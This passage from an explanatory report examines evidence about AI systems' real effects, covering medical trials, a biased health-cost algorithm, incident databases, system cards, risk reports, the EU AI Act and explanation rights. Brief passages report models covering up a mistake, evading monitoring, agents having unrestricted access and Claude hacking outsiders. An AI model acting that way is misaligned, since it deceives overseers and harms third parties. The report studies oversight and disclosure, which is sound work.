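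| Outcome audit | The system's outputs and people's later outcomes | Errors in the outputs, and differences in error between groups | People without a recorded outcome |
| Incident reports | Usually nothing, since each report describes one case | At most a plausible cause in that case | People whose harm nobody noticed, connected with AI or reported |
| Usage data | Amounts and kinds of use | Nothing alone, though it shows how many people the system could have affected | People who never used the system but felt its effects |

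A before-and-after comparison is easy to make but also easy to misread. Suppose the bank introduces its assistant in January and the share of applicants it refuses rises from 30 to 36 percent. Interest rates also rose that month. If the refusal rate at branches without the assistant rose from 30 to 34 percent, the better estimate of the assistant's effect is 2 percentage points rather than 6. That estimate assumes that refusal rates at both sets of branches would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. People who heard about the refusals and never applied aren't counted in any of these percentages.

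Outcome audits of lending have a similar gap. A bank can check whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it has no repayment record for the people it refused, so it can't easily count wrongful refusals.

Laboratory studies of people given explanations also assign participants at random, but they measure decisions on set tasks, with no real outcome such as a loan at stake. The impact assessments that some laws require before a system goes into use predict its effects rather than measure them.

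### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported reading. The AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up, and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) gives the counts behind them.

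| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (found between screenings) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so with AI support it is 338 / (338 + 82). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI support, but this difference was not significant (95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more).

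Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects. The interval cancer rate measures how often women cleared by screening are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment, and those cancers are often more aggressive. Sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4 percent. About two thirds of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening.

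Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and diagnosing them earlier could still help. Others might never have caused illness, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish these cases, and neither measure shows whether fewer women will die.

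ecancer presents the 12 percent as an established reduction, which the confidence interval doesn't support. But the trial's main purpose was to find out whether AI support made interval cancers more common, with a 20 percent increase as the limit. The interval excludes an increase that large. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, so the result is good evidence that they can read far fewer images without a large rise in missed cancers.

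The women were randomly assigned, so the differences can be attributed to the whole arrangement of AI system, triage rule and radiologists. The trial can't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the triage. It used one AI system and one type of mammography device in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether some racial or ethnic groups benefited less.

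### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Few studies of AI in primary care report effects on patients. Of the 11 studies in the systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, eight reported effects on clinicians and only five reported effects on patients. The difficulty, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), is that an outcome such as death matters more than one close to the model, such as the quality of a doctor's notes, but is harder to attribute to the model because it has many other causes. Randomisation keeps those other causes from systematically favouring one group, but they still add chance variation, so a trial needs many patients.

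The Kenyan note-checking tool, AI Consult, has since gone through such a trial. According to Michigan Public (2026), it used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best ones, to check clinical officers' notes in the background. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged which patients had treatment failure within 14 days.

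Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Because the raw failure rate was higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower, the trial is weak evidence of either benefit or harm. The trial report concludes that any benefit is probably modest. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool did improve the officers' notes and clinical decisions.

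Treatment rarely failed in either group, so better decisions may have had little room to affect this outcome. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. It would need more if it randomised officers instead of patients. Two weeks is also too short to show most benefits of catching a chronic disease early.

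One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public about a child whose condition she would have missed "on any other day". She credits the tool with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Her claim is about what would have happened to one patient without the tool, and it is quite believable because she knows what she had been about to do. It is also compatible with the trial, since an average effect can be near zero if the tool helps a few patients, harms a few others and makes no difference to the rest.

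### The health score that predicted cost

In the 2010s, US health systems used commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offered extra care, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools like these scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of them in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had unusual access to its inputs, scores and training target, and to the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

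The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which equally sick patients had equal chances, and the share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this well. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to have roughly the same costs. But costs understate need for people who have trouble getting care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' relative need for care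 even though it predicted costs accurately.

A faithful account of the model's computation would have shown that it used insurance claims to produce a sound estimate of cost. Feature attribution might have correctly ranked past costs highest. Someone who knew the target was cost might have suspected a problem, but researchers found the harm only by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results, which the model was not predicting.

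To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (from emergencies and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity, because the rest of the training procedure stayed the same.

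Doctors corrected little of the racial bias in the scores. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and the group that enrolled was 19.2 percent Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3 percent.

The audit measured who got access to extra care. It did not measure how much healthier the excluded patients would have been with that care, or whom doctors would have chosen without an algorithm. The 46.5 percent figure comes from comparing the algorithm with a fairer selection rule, not with having no algorithm. The audit did not cover uninsured people, and it may have understated the gap because it relied on medical records, which miss more illness in people who see doctors less often.

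The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent company of Optum, which had developed the algorithm. They told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product.

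Although the cause was known and a remedy had been tested, many of the biased algorithms were still in use more than four years later, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. He proposed that public health programmes make developers state what an algorithm predicts and check its accuracy on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. These requirements don't involve examining the algorithm's internal workings. They would have prevented a developer from selling a cost prediction as a prediction of need, but they work only where someone has a good measure of need to check against.

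### Incident databases

The health-cost algorithm has an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. The entry draws on news coverage of the study, so the harm entered the database only after researchers with rare access to the data had found it and journalists had reported it.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident has to pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit its definition. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, fewer than 2 percent would enter the database. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers who can attract attention are the most likely to get in, while slow, widely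 spread harms are the least likely. One of the paper's examples of a harm likely to be missed is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language.

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's incident monitor held 9,218. The monitor collects news articles automatically and treats related articles that appear more than four days apart as possibly separate events, so it can count one incident several times. The researchers searched it for cases of US chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries, which came down to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general stories.

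Rising counts are also hard to interpret, because they mix the amount of reporting, the amount of use and the rate of harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these for conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers combined this figure with estimates of ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users in the US and its share of chatbot web traffic to estimate that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 (60 percent) and 4 million in 2025 (33 percent). The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two thirds even though they made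 up a smaller share of conversations.

These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots have the same kinds of conversations and the same failure rate as ChatGPT. After making rough allowances for error, the researchers calculated a 59 percent chance that use had risen while harm per use had fallen. The figures also count responses rather than effects on people. Without a chatbot, some users might have called a friend or a crisis line, and others might have talked to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis would have to subtract any harm the chatbots prevented.

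Incident reports can still show what kinds of harm occur, including harm to people whom usage data would miss. Jiao and colleagues coded 1,331 incidents involving children. In one, students at a Spanish school used a commercial app to make abusive fake images of classmates who had never used it. Across all the incidents, harm occurred more often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting than alongside a defect in the model. This fits the cases of the school weapons detector and the health score, but the coders agreed only moderately on which failure to assign to each incident. The sources may also bias the result this way, since a journalist can usually find out that a school had no human check but not what happened inside the model.

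*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools. An entry for the loan applicant might say that a bank's AI had refused her because of someone else's debts, but it would not contain the trace needed to find out why. Companies have such records. According to the AI Incident Database, they are in many ways best placed to catalogue incidents, but they hesitate because a documented harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against them.

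## Evidence from documentation

Much of what outsiders know about an AI system comes from documents that its developer or operator wrote. Software records a trace during a run, but a document's writers decide what goes into it, so the document may be incomplete or wrong. It still shows what the organisation was willing to state under its own name on a particular date.

### What each document records

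Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet of facts with each component. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer set questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, which uses suit it and who maintains it. The main readers are developers choosing training data. A datasheet for the records used to train the bank's scoring tool might show that they cover only approved borrowers, so nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

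Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced a similar format for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document, mainly for developers and buyers, that gives a model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by group and condition. Buyers of the health score used in US hospitals could have learned from a model card that the score predicted cost rather than need.

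A system card is a developer's published report on a model's or system's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards, and may run to hundreds of pages. A risk report instead argues for a conclusion about how much harm a developer's models might cause, and can cover several models at once, including unreleased ones. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example, written as practice for requirements that the company's own policy might later impose. It concludes that the risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with one internal and one independent review.

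A technical file is documentation that a provider prepares for regulators, who may be the only outsiders to see it. A public register, such as those run by the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, lists the algorithms that government bodies use. An entry typically names the responsible body and describes the tool's purpose, its data and the role of staff in the decision. These registers are intended for citizens and journalists, but would not list the bank's assistant because the bank is a private company.

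| Document | Internal mechanisms | Behaviour under test | Information and tool use | Downstream effects | Governance and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | None | None | Training data only | Warnings about unsuitable uses | Who collected and maintains the data |
| Model card | Type of model | Main subject | Little | Warnings about unsuitable uses | Owner and intended uses |
| System card | Sometimes a chapter | Main subject | Tests of agents with tools | Little | Release decision |
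| Risk report | Some, as support for the argument | Much | Monitoring of the developer's own use | Estimates of possible harm | Safeguards and decisions |
| Technical file | Design and architecture | Test reports | Expected inputs and logging | Predicted risks and a monitoring plan | Main subject |
| Public register | Little | Little | Data sources | Sometimes an impact assessment | Main subject |

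Internal mechanisms get little space because few developers have findings to report. Information and tool use, and downstream effects, also get little space, mostly because organisations usually write these documents before a system is in wide use, when there are no later runs to record or affected people to count. The refused applicant could not learn from any of the six which credit file the bank had used.

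### The system card for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, has more than 240 pages. Most of the pages cover behavioural tests, including tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, tests for misaligned behaviour, and standard benchmarks. A 32-page section covers the model's internals, including its evaluation awareness.

The other layers get much less space. Four pages cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Two trials measure how much the model helps people with biological tasks, and these are the card's closest evidence on downstream effects. The tests on user wellbeing examine the model's replies rather than what happened to users, and Anthropic put them in an appendix because so few people would have access to the model. Governance gets three pages on the release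 decision and one line naming Anthropic Ireland as the provider in the European Economic Area.

The account of the training data is also brief. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It omits the datasets' names and proportions, which a datasheet would include.

Readers can check some of the card's claims much more easily than others:

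| Claim | Who could check it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is not offering the model to the general public | Anyone | The deployment |
| The company's web crawler follows website owners' instructions | Website owners, from their own server logs | The company's conduct |
| The model reached certain scores on public benchmarks | Partners and testers with access | The model |
| Certain features were active when the model covered up a mistake | Anthropic, or someone it gives access to the activations | The model |
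| A 24-hour review came before wide internal use | Anthropic's staff, or someone with access to its records | The company's conduct |

Outsiders can't rerun the public benchmarks on this model, as they could for most models, because Anthropic gives access only to selected partners for cybersecurity work. External testers, including government organisations, did examine the model, so readers without access don't have to rely on Anthropic alone, but they still depend on what Anthropic and the testers chose to publish.

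According to the changelog at the front of the card, Anthropic removed a quotation one day after publication that was attributed to Mythos Preview but had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Only someone with the original transcripts could have found this error. Anthropic also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation that studies whether AI systems have welfare. An outsider could have found that error by comparing the card with Eleos's report.

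Most of the results in the system card concern a model, despite the card's name. Anthropic tested the final version with its safeguards unless the card states otherwise, but some results come from earlier versions or from a "helpful only" version without safeguards. The card also can't show how the model behaves once a partner adds its own instructions, tools and permissions.

The date of the card matters too. An early version of the model was available for wide use inside Anthropic from 24 February, six weeks before the public could read about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for risks from misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. The delay supports this view, because an assessment at public release would have come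 after any harm the model did inside the company during those six weeks.

### Two indexes of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a broader view of what companies usually disclose than a single system card can. The index, which has had three editions, scores large AI developers on whether they disclose each of 100 specific pieces of information, called indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes how researchers choose the indicators and companies, gather information, score it, and then let the companies clarify their practices.

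| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same as 2023 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised | 41 |

The 2025 figures come from the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which reports a fall of 17 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* gives the 2025 average as 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

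The revised indicators are harder to satisfy, so the 17-point fall in the mean score may overstate how much more secretive companies have become. The sample also changed, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney received scores for the first time. If the nine other companies had averaged 48 and the four newcomers 25, the overall mean would have been about 41, and the newcomers would account for 7 of the 17 points. The falls at Meta and Mistral can't come from a change in the sample, but the harder indicators may explain part of them. Scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators would separate the effect of the harder indicators from that of reduced disclosure.

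The earlier rise has a similar problem. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) explains that the researchers asked developers to submit reports on every indicator in 2024 but not in 2023. Some of the 21-point gain may therefore show only that companies disclose more when asked, which is useful to know because asking takes little effort.

In the 2025 results, companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry.

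The AI Agent Index covers products instead of companies. For the latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues selected 30 widely used agents and looked for public information on 45 points for each, such as its tools, the approvals it needs and its safety tests. They didn't calculate an overall score. They found nothing for 198 of the 1,350 entries, and the gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with other people's websites and software. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and the developers of 23 had published no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a system card of their own.

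Most of these agents run on language models from a few large companies, which do publish system cards for the models. A buyer might therefore find a long report on the model but almost nothing about the safety of the agent built around it.

### METR's review of withheld evidence

Readers of public documents usually can't tell how much the missing material would change their understanding. In October 2026, reviewers compared a developer's public case with a fuller internal version.

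The public version was Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its first part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and sets out the argument as eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that undetected severe misalignment that is present in all circumstances is "very unlikely". Four further claims support the latter, including claims about experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. The numbered claims make the argument easier to criticize, because a reader who rejects one can see which conclusions depend on it.

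Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

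The reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement. When a more capable model arrives, the risk may stay low if that was due to safeguards working well, but it may rise if it was low because earlier models weren't able to cause a catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Public evidence can mislead in this way even if every published statement is true. Suppose a company's monitoring caught 14 of 20 examples of misbehaviour, a success rate of 70 percent. If the company publishes only 10 of those examples, including 9 that were caught, a reader would estimate a rate of 90 percent.

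Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. A careful company might therefore withhold an account of how a model got past the monitoring. Withholding such accounts makes the public record look better than the full one, even if the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone. One review can't establish how often this happens elsewhere, but the same reason for secrecy applies to any developer that monitors for misuse or sabotage.

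Evidence outside a document can also make its conclusion more credible. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, which covers the risk that AI might take over research and speed it up dangerously. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A conclusion may be correct even if the document supports it poorly, so readers have to judge the conclusion separately from the document's evidence for it.

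Anthropic responds to the problem of secrecy by giving selected evaluators access similar to an employee's and letting them publish their conclusions. METR used extensive non-public data for two documents that followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

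This arrangement is better than relying on the developer alone, since the evaluators can disagree in public and have done so. But the public still can't repeat their reasoning and has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, so the evaluators' independence and their right to report redactions are especially important.

### What the EU AI Act asks providers to write down

All the disclosures described above were voluntary or followed a company's own policy. The EU's AI Act legally requires documentation from providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk, so the bank's assistant is a good example of a high-risk system.

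The provider of a high-risk system has to prepare a technical file containing, among other things:

- the system's purpose, version, and connections to other software and hardware
- its design, the main choices behind it, and what it optimises for
- the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of its training data
- the measures that let people oversee it
- its test results, with test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
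- its known limits, including its accuracy for particular groups, and the risks it may create
- a plan for monitoring it once it is in use

The provider keeps this file for ten years and shows it to authorities on request. Deployers such as the bank receive instructions for use, which cover the system's accuracy, limits and oversight. The public gets less information, through an EU database that holds a short entry for most high-risk systems. Each entry gives the provider's name, the intended purpose, and a basic description of the inputs and how the system works.

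High-risk systems must also log events automatically while they run, which provides some evidence about information and tool use. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for certain biometric systems, so a lending system's log might not record which credit file the system used. Zhu and Pu found this kind of detail essential for tracing a failure.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the assistant, have other duties. They prepare technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, covering the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power, energy use and test results. They give different information to companies that build systems on the model, so they can understand its abilities and limits. They also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers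 of freely licensed open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, the documentation also covers evaluation strategies and adversarial testing.

These duties fill some of the gaps that the transparency index found, especially on training data and computing power, though mostly for regulators rather than the public. They add less on internal mechanisms, because a provider has to describe a model's architecture and design but doesn't have to explain which computations produce a given output. The technical file covers downstream effects mainly as predicted risks, with a plan for collecting evidence later.

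### Can a document be more than a formality?

Critics object that a company can fill in every field of a documentation template without making its system any safer, and that staff who spend time on the template have less time for testing. The same objection applies to the transparency index, because it measures disclosure. A company that truthfully disclosed terrible practices could score higher than a careful company that published little.

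The objection fits the loan case well. Suppose the technical file contains the sentence "An officer reviews every draft letter before the bank sends it." The sentence is true, and an inspector could confirm it from the signatures, but it omits that forty drafts are waiting for the officer and that her screen doesn't show the credit file.

Some companies publish facts that make them look bad, which a company interested only in appearances would probably leave out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several examples from Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one instance unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. It had also let the grading used in training affect the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly.

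The main reply to the objection is that people can later test a dated written claim and hold its author accountable for it. This has already happened with several of Anthropic's claims. For example, Anthropic's February risk report summarised a staff survey about how well the company's model could do research, and METR found that the summary counted a missing response as a negative one. If Anthropic had written only that staff were unconcerned, there would have been no count to correct.

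In August 2026, Anthropic raised two of its earlier risk ratings. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Because the earlier ratings were in writing, readers could see that they had changed and ask why.

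Written commitments can work in the same way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in October between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's criticisms included the third version of the company's safety policy, which dropped earlier unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. He also cited a letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The written record forced a public answer but did not stop the company from changing its policy.

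The reply also depends on how specific a claim is. Anyone with the survey responses can check a count. A rating of "very low" risk is much harder to test, since most people would expect a year without a catastrophe whether the risk was very low or merely low. Checking a claim also requires access to the evidence. METR had access because Anthropic agreed to share it, and the public learned of the classifier gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

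Documentation is therefore most useful when it contains statements that a later investigator could disprove. If the bank's file stated, "An officer compares the address on the credit file with the address on the application," an investigator could use the stored record and the officer's account to show that nobody had done so for this applicant. The bank would then have to explain why it had signed that statement.

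## Evidence from law and investigation: who is responsible

An investigator who has shown that nobody compared the addresses still has to find out whose job that was. An explanation at the layer of governance and responsibility identifies the people or organisations that chose what the system was for, accepted its risks, could have stepped in, and must answer for the result.

Suppose the bank's head of lending bought the assistant to cut the wait for a decision from three days to one. A risk committee approved it on the understanding that officers would check every draft. An operations manager who never saw the committee's minutes then gave each officer forty drafts a morning. The officer could have stopped the letter. The bank has to answer to the applicant, whatever its staff agreed among themselves.

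The evidence for such statements is mostly documents and testimony, such as minutes, contracts, emails, job descriptions and interviews. Minutes record what a committee decided but seldom what it assumed, and people who fear blame may remember selectively. Records written before the complaint are usually better evidence than later recollections, because their writers had less reason to shift blame.

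Official investigators can demand evidence that researchers have to request. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, gives new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The Office can also order a company to keep data and explain its system, and a company that gives misleading answers risks a fine. These powers cover only the systems the Office supervises itself, such as those a provider builds on its own general-purpose model.

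### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the story of a drunken ship's captain in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) to show how many meanings "responsible" has. A storm can be responsible for the loss of a ship, but nobody can blame it, sue it or demand an explanation from it. Four meanings matter for the loan.

| Kind | Meaning | What settles it | In the loan case |
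|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Someone's act or omission made a difference to the result | Traces, tests and comparisons | The engineer whose software matched files by name, and the officer who signed |
| Blame | Someone did wrong and has no good excuse | What they knew, what they could do, and what others could fairly expect of them | Perhaps the manager, if he knew that forty drafts left no time for checks |
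| Legal liability | The law attaches a consequence, such as paying damages | Statutes, contracts and courts | Probably the bank, even if no single employee is to blame |
| Duty to give an account | Someone has to explain a decision to a person entitled to ask | A role, a contract or a statute | The bank, even if the refusal was correct |

The officer's signature is a cause of the refusal in Woodward's sense, since without it no letter would have gone out. But if she had three hours for forty drafts, she had four and a half minutes for each, on a screen that did not show the credit file. It would be hard to blame her for missing the address. The bank may still have to pay for her mistake, because many legal systems hold employers liable for what employees do at work.

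The duty to give an account differs from the other three because it doesn't depend on harm or error. An applicant needs the explanation to find out whether anything went wrong.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how much such a duty can require. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a woman known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

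The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the court ruled that this was not enough. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, declined because it thought the company had met its obligation, although the company had disclosed nothing more.

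CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which found signs that the company's information was wrong. It suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. A court-appointed expert thought she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

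The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required. In February 2025 the judges answered that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Because of the word "actually", the law requires the explanation to be faithful to the method used. If equal weighting gave a good score but another calculation led to the refusal, the company has to explain that calculation and how the two differ.

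The judges also held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough to let people contest a decision, which is the purpose of the right. The company still has to explain the decision when the process is complex. The judges suggested the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

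A company's explanation therefore has to be both faithful and brief, which is easy with a three-term formula but much harder with a model that uses 400 inputs. Any short account of such a model leaves something out, and the judgment gives no test for how much a company may omit. In the loan case, a counterfactual could be true and still rest on another customer's debts. The applicant would then get more from seeing the personal data the bank used, which the judges treat as a separate right from the right to an explanation.

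The Court of Justice of the European Union found that Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it ruled out access, as a general rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must instead show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data. This could matter to the loan applicant, because the credit file the bank used is another customer's. The bank might be right not to send it to her, but an authority could look at it and confirm that the address was different.

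The decision in CK's case was fully automated, but the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may also apply to a bank whose officer signs each letter, though the bank could argue otherwise. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. European data protection authorities also hold that human review must be more than a token gesture. The applicant's right to an explanation may therefore depend on how well the officer could review the application in four and a half minutes.

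### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, which reproduces the provision as amended, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that the deployer based on the output of a high-risk system. The system must fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness. The right doesn't apply to systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

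| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to explain | The controller, which decides why and how to use personal data | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones based on a listed high-risk system, with such effects, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles applied to their data, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The AI system's role in the decision-making procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
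| If a human made the final decision | Usually no right | The right still applies |

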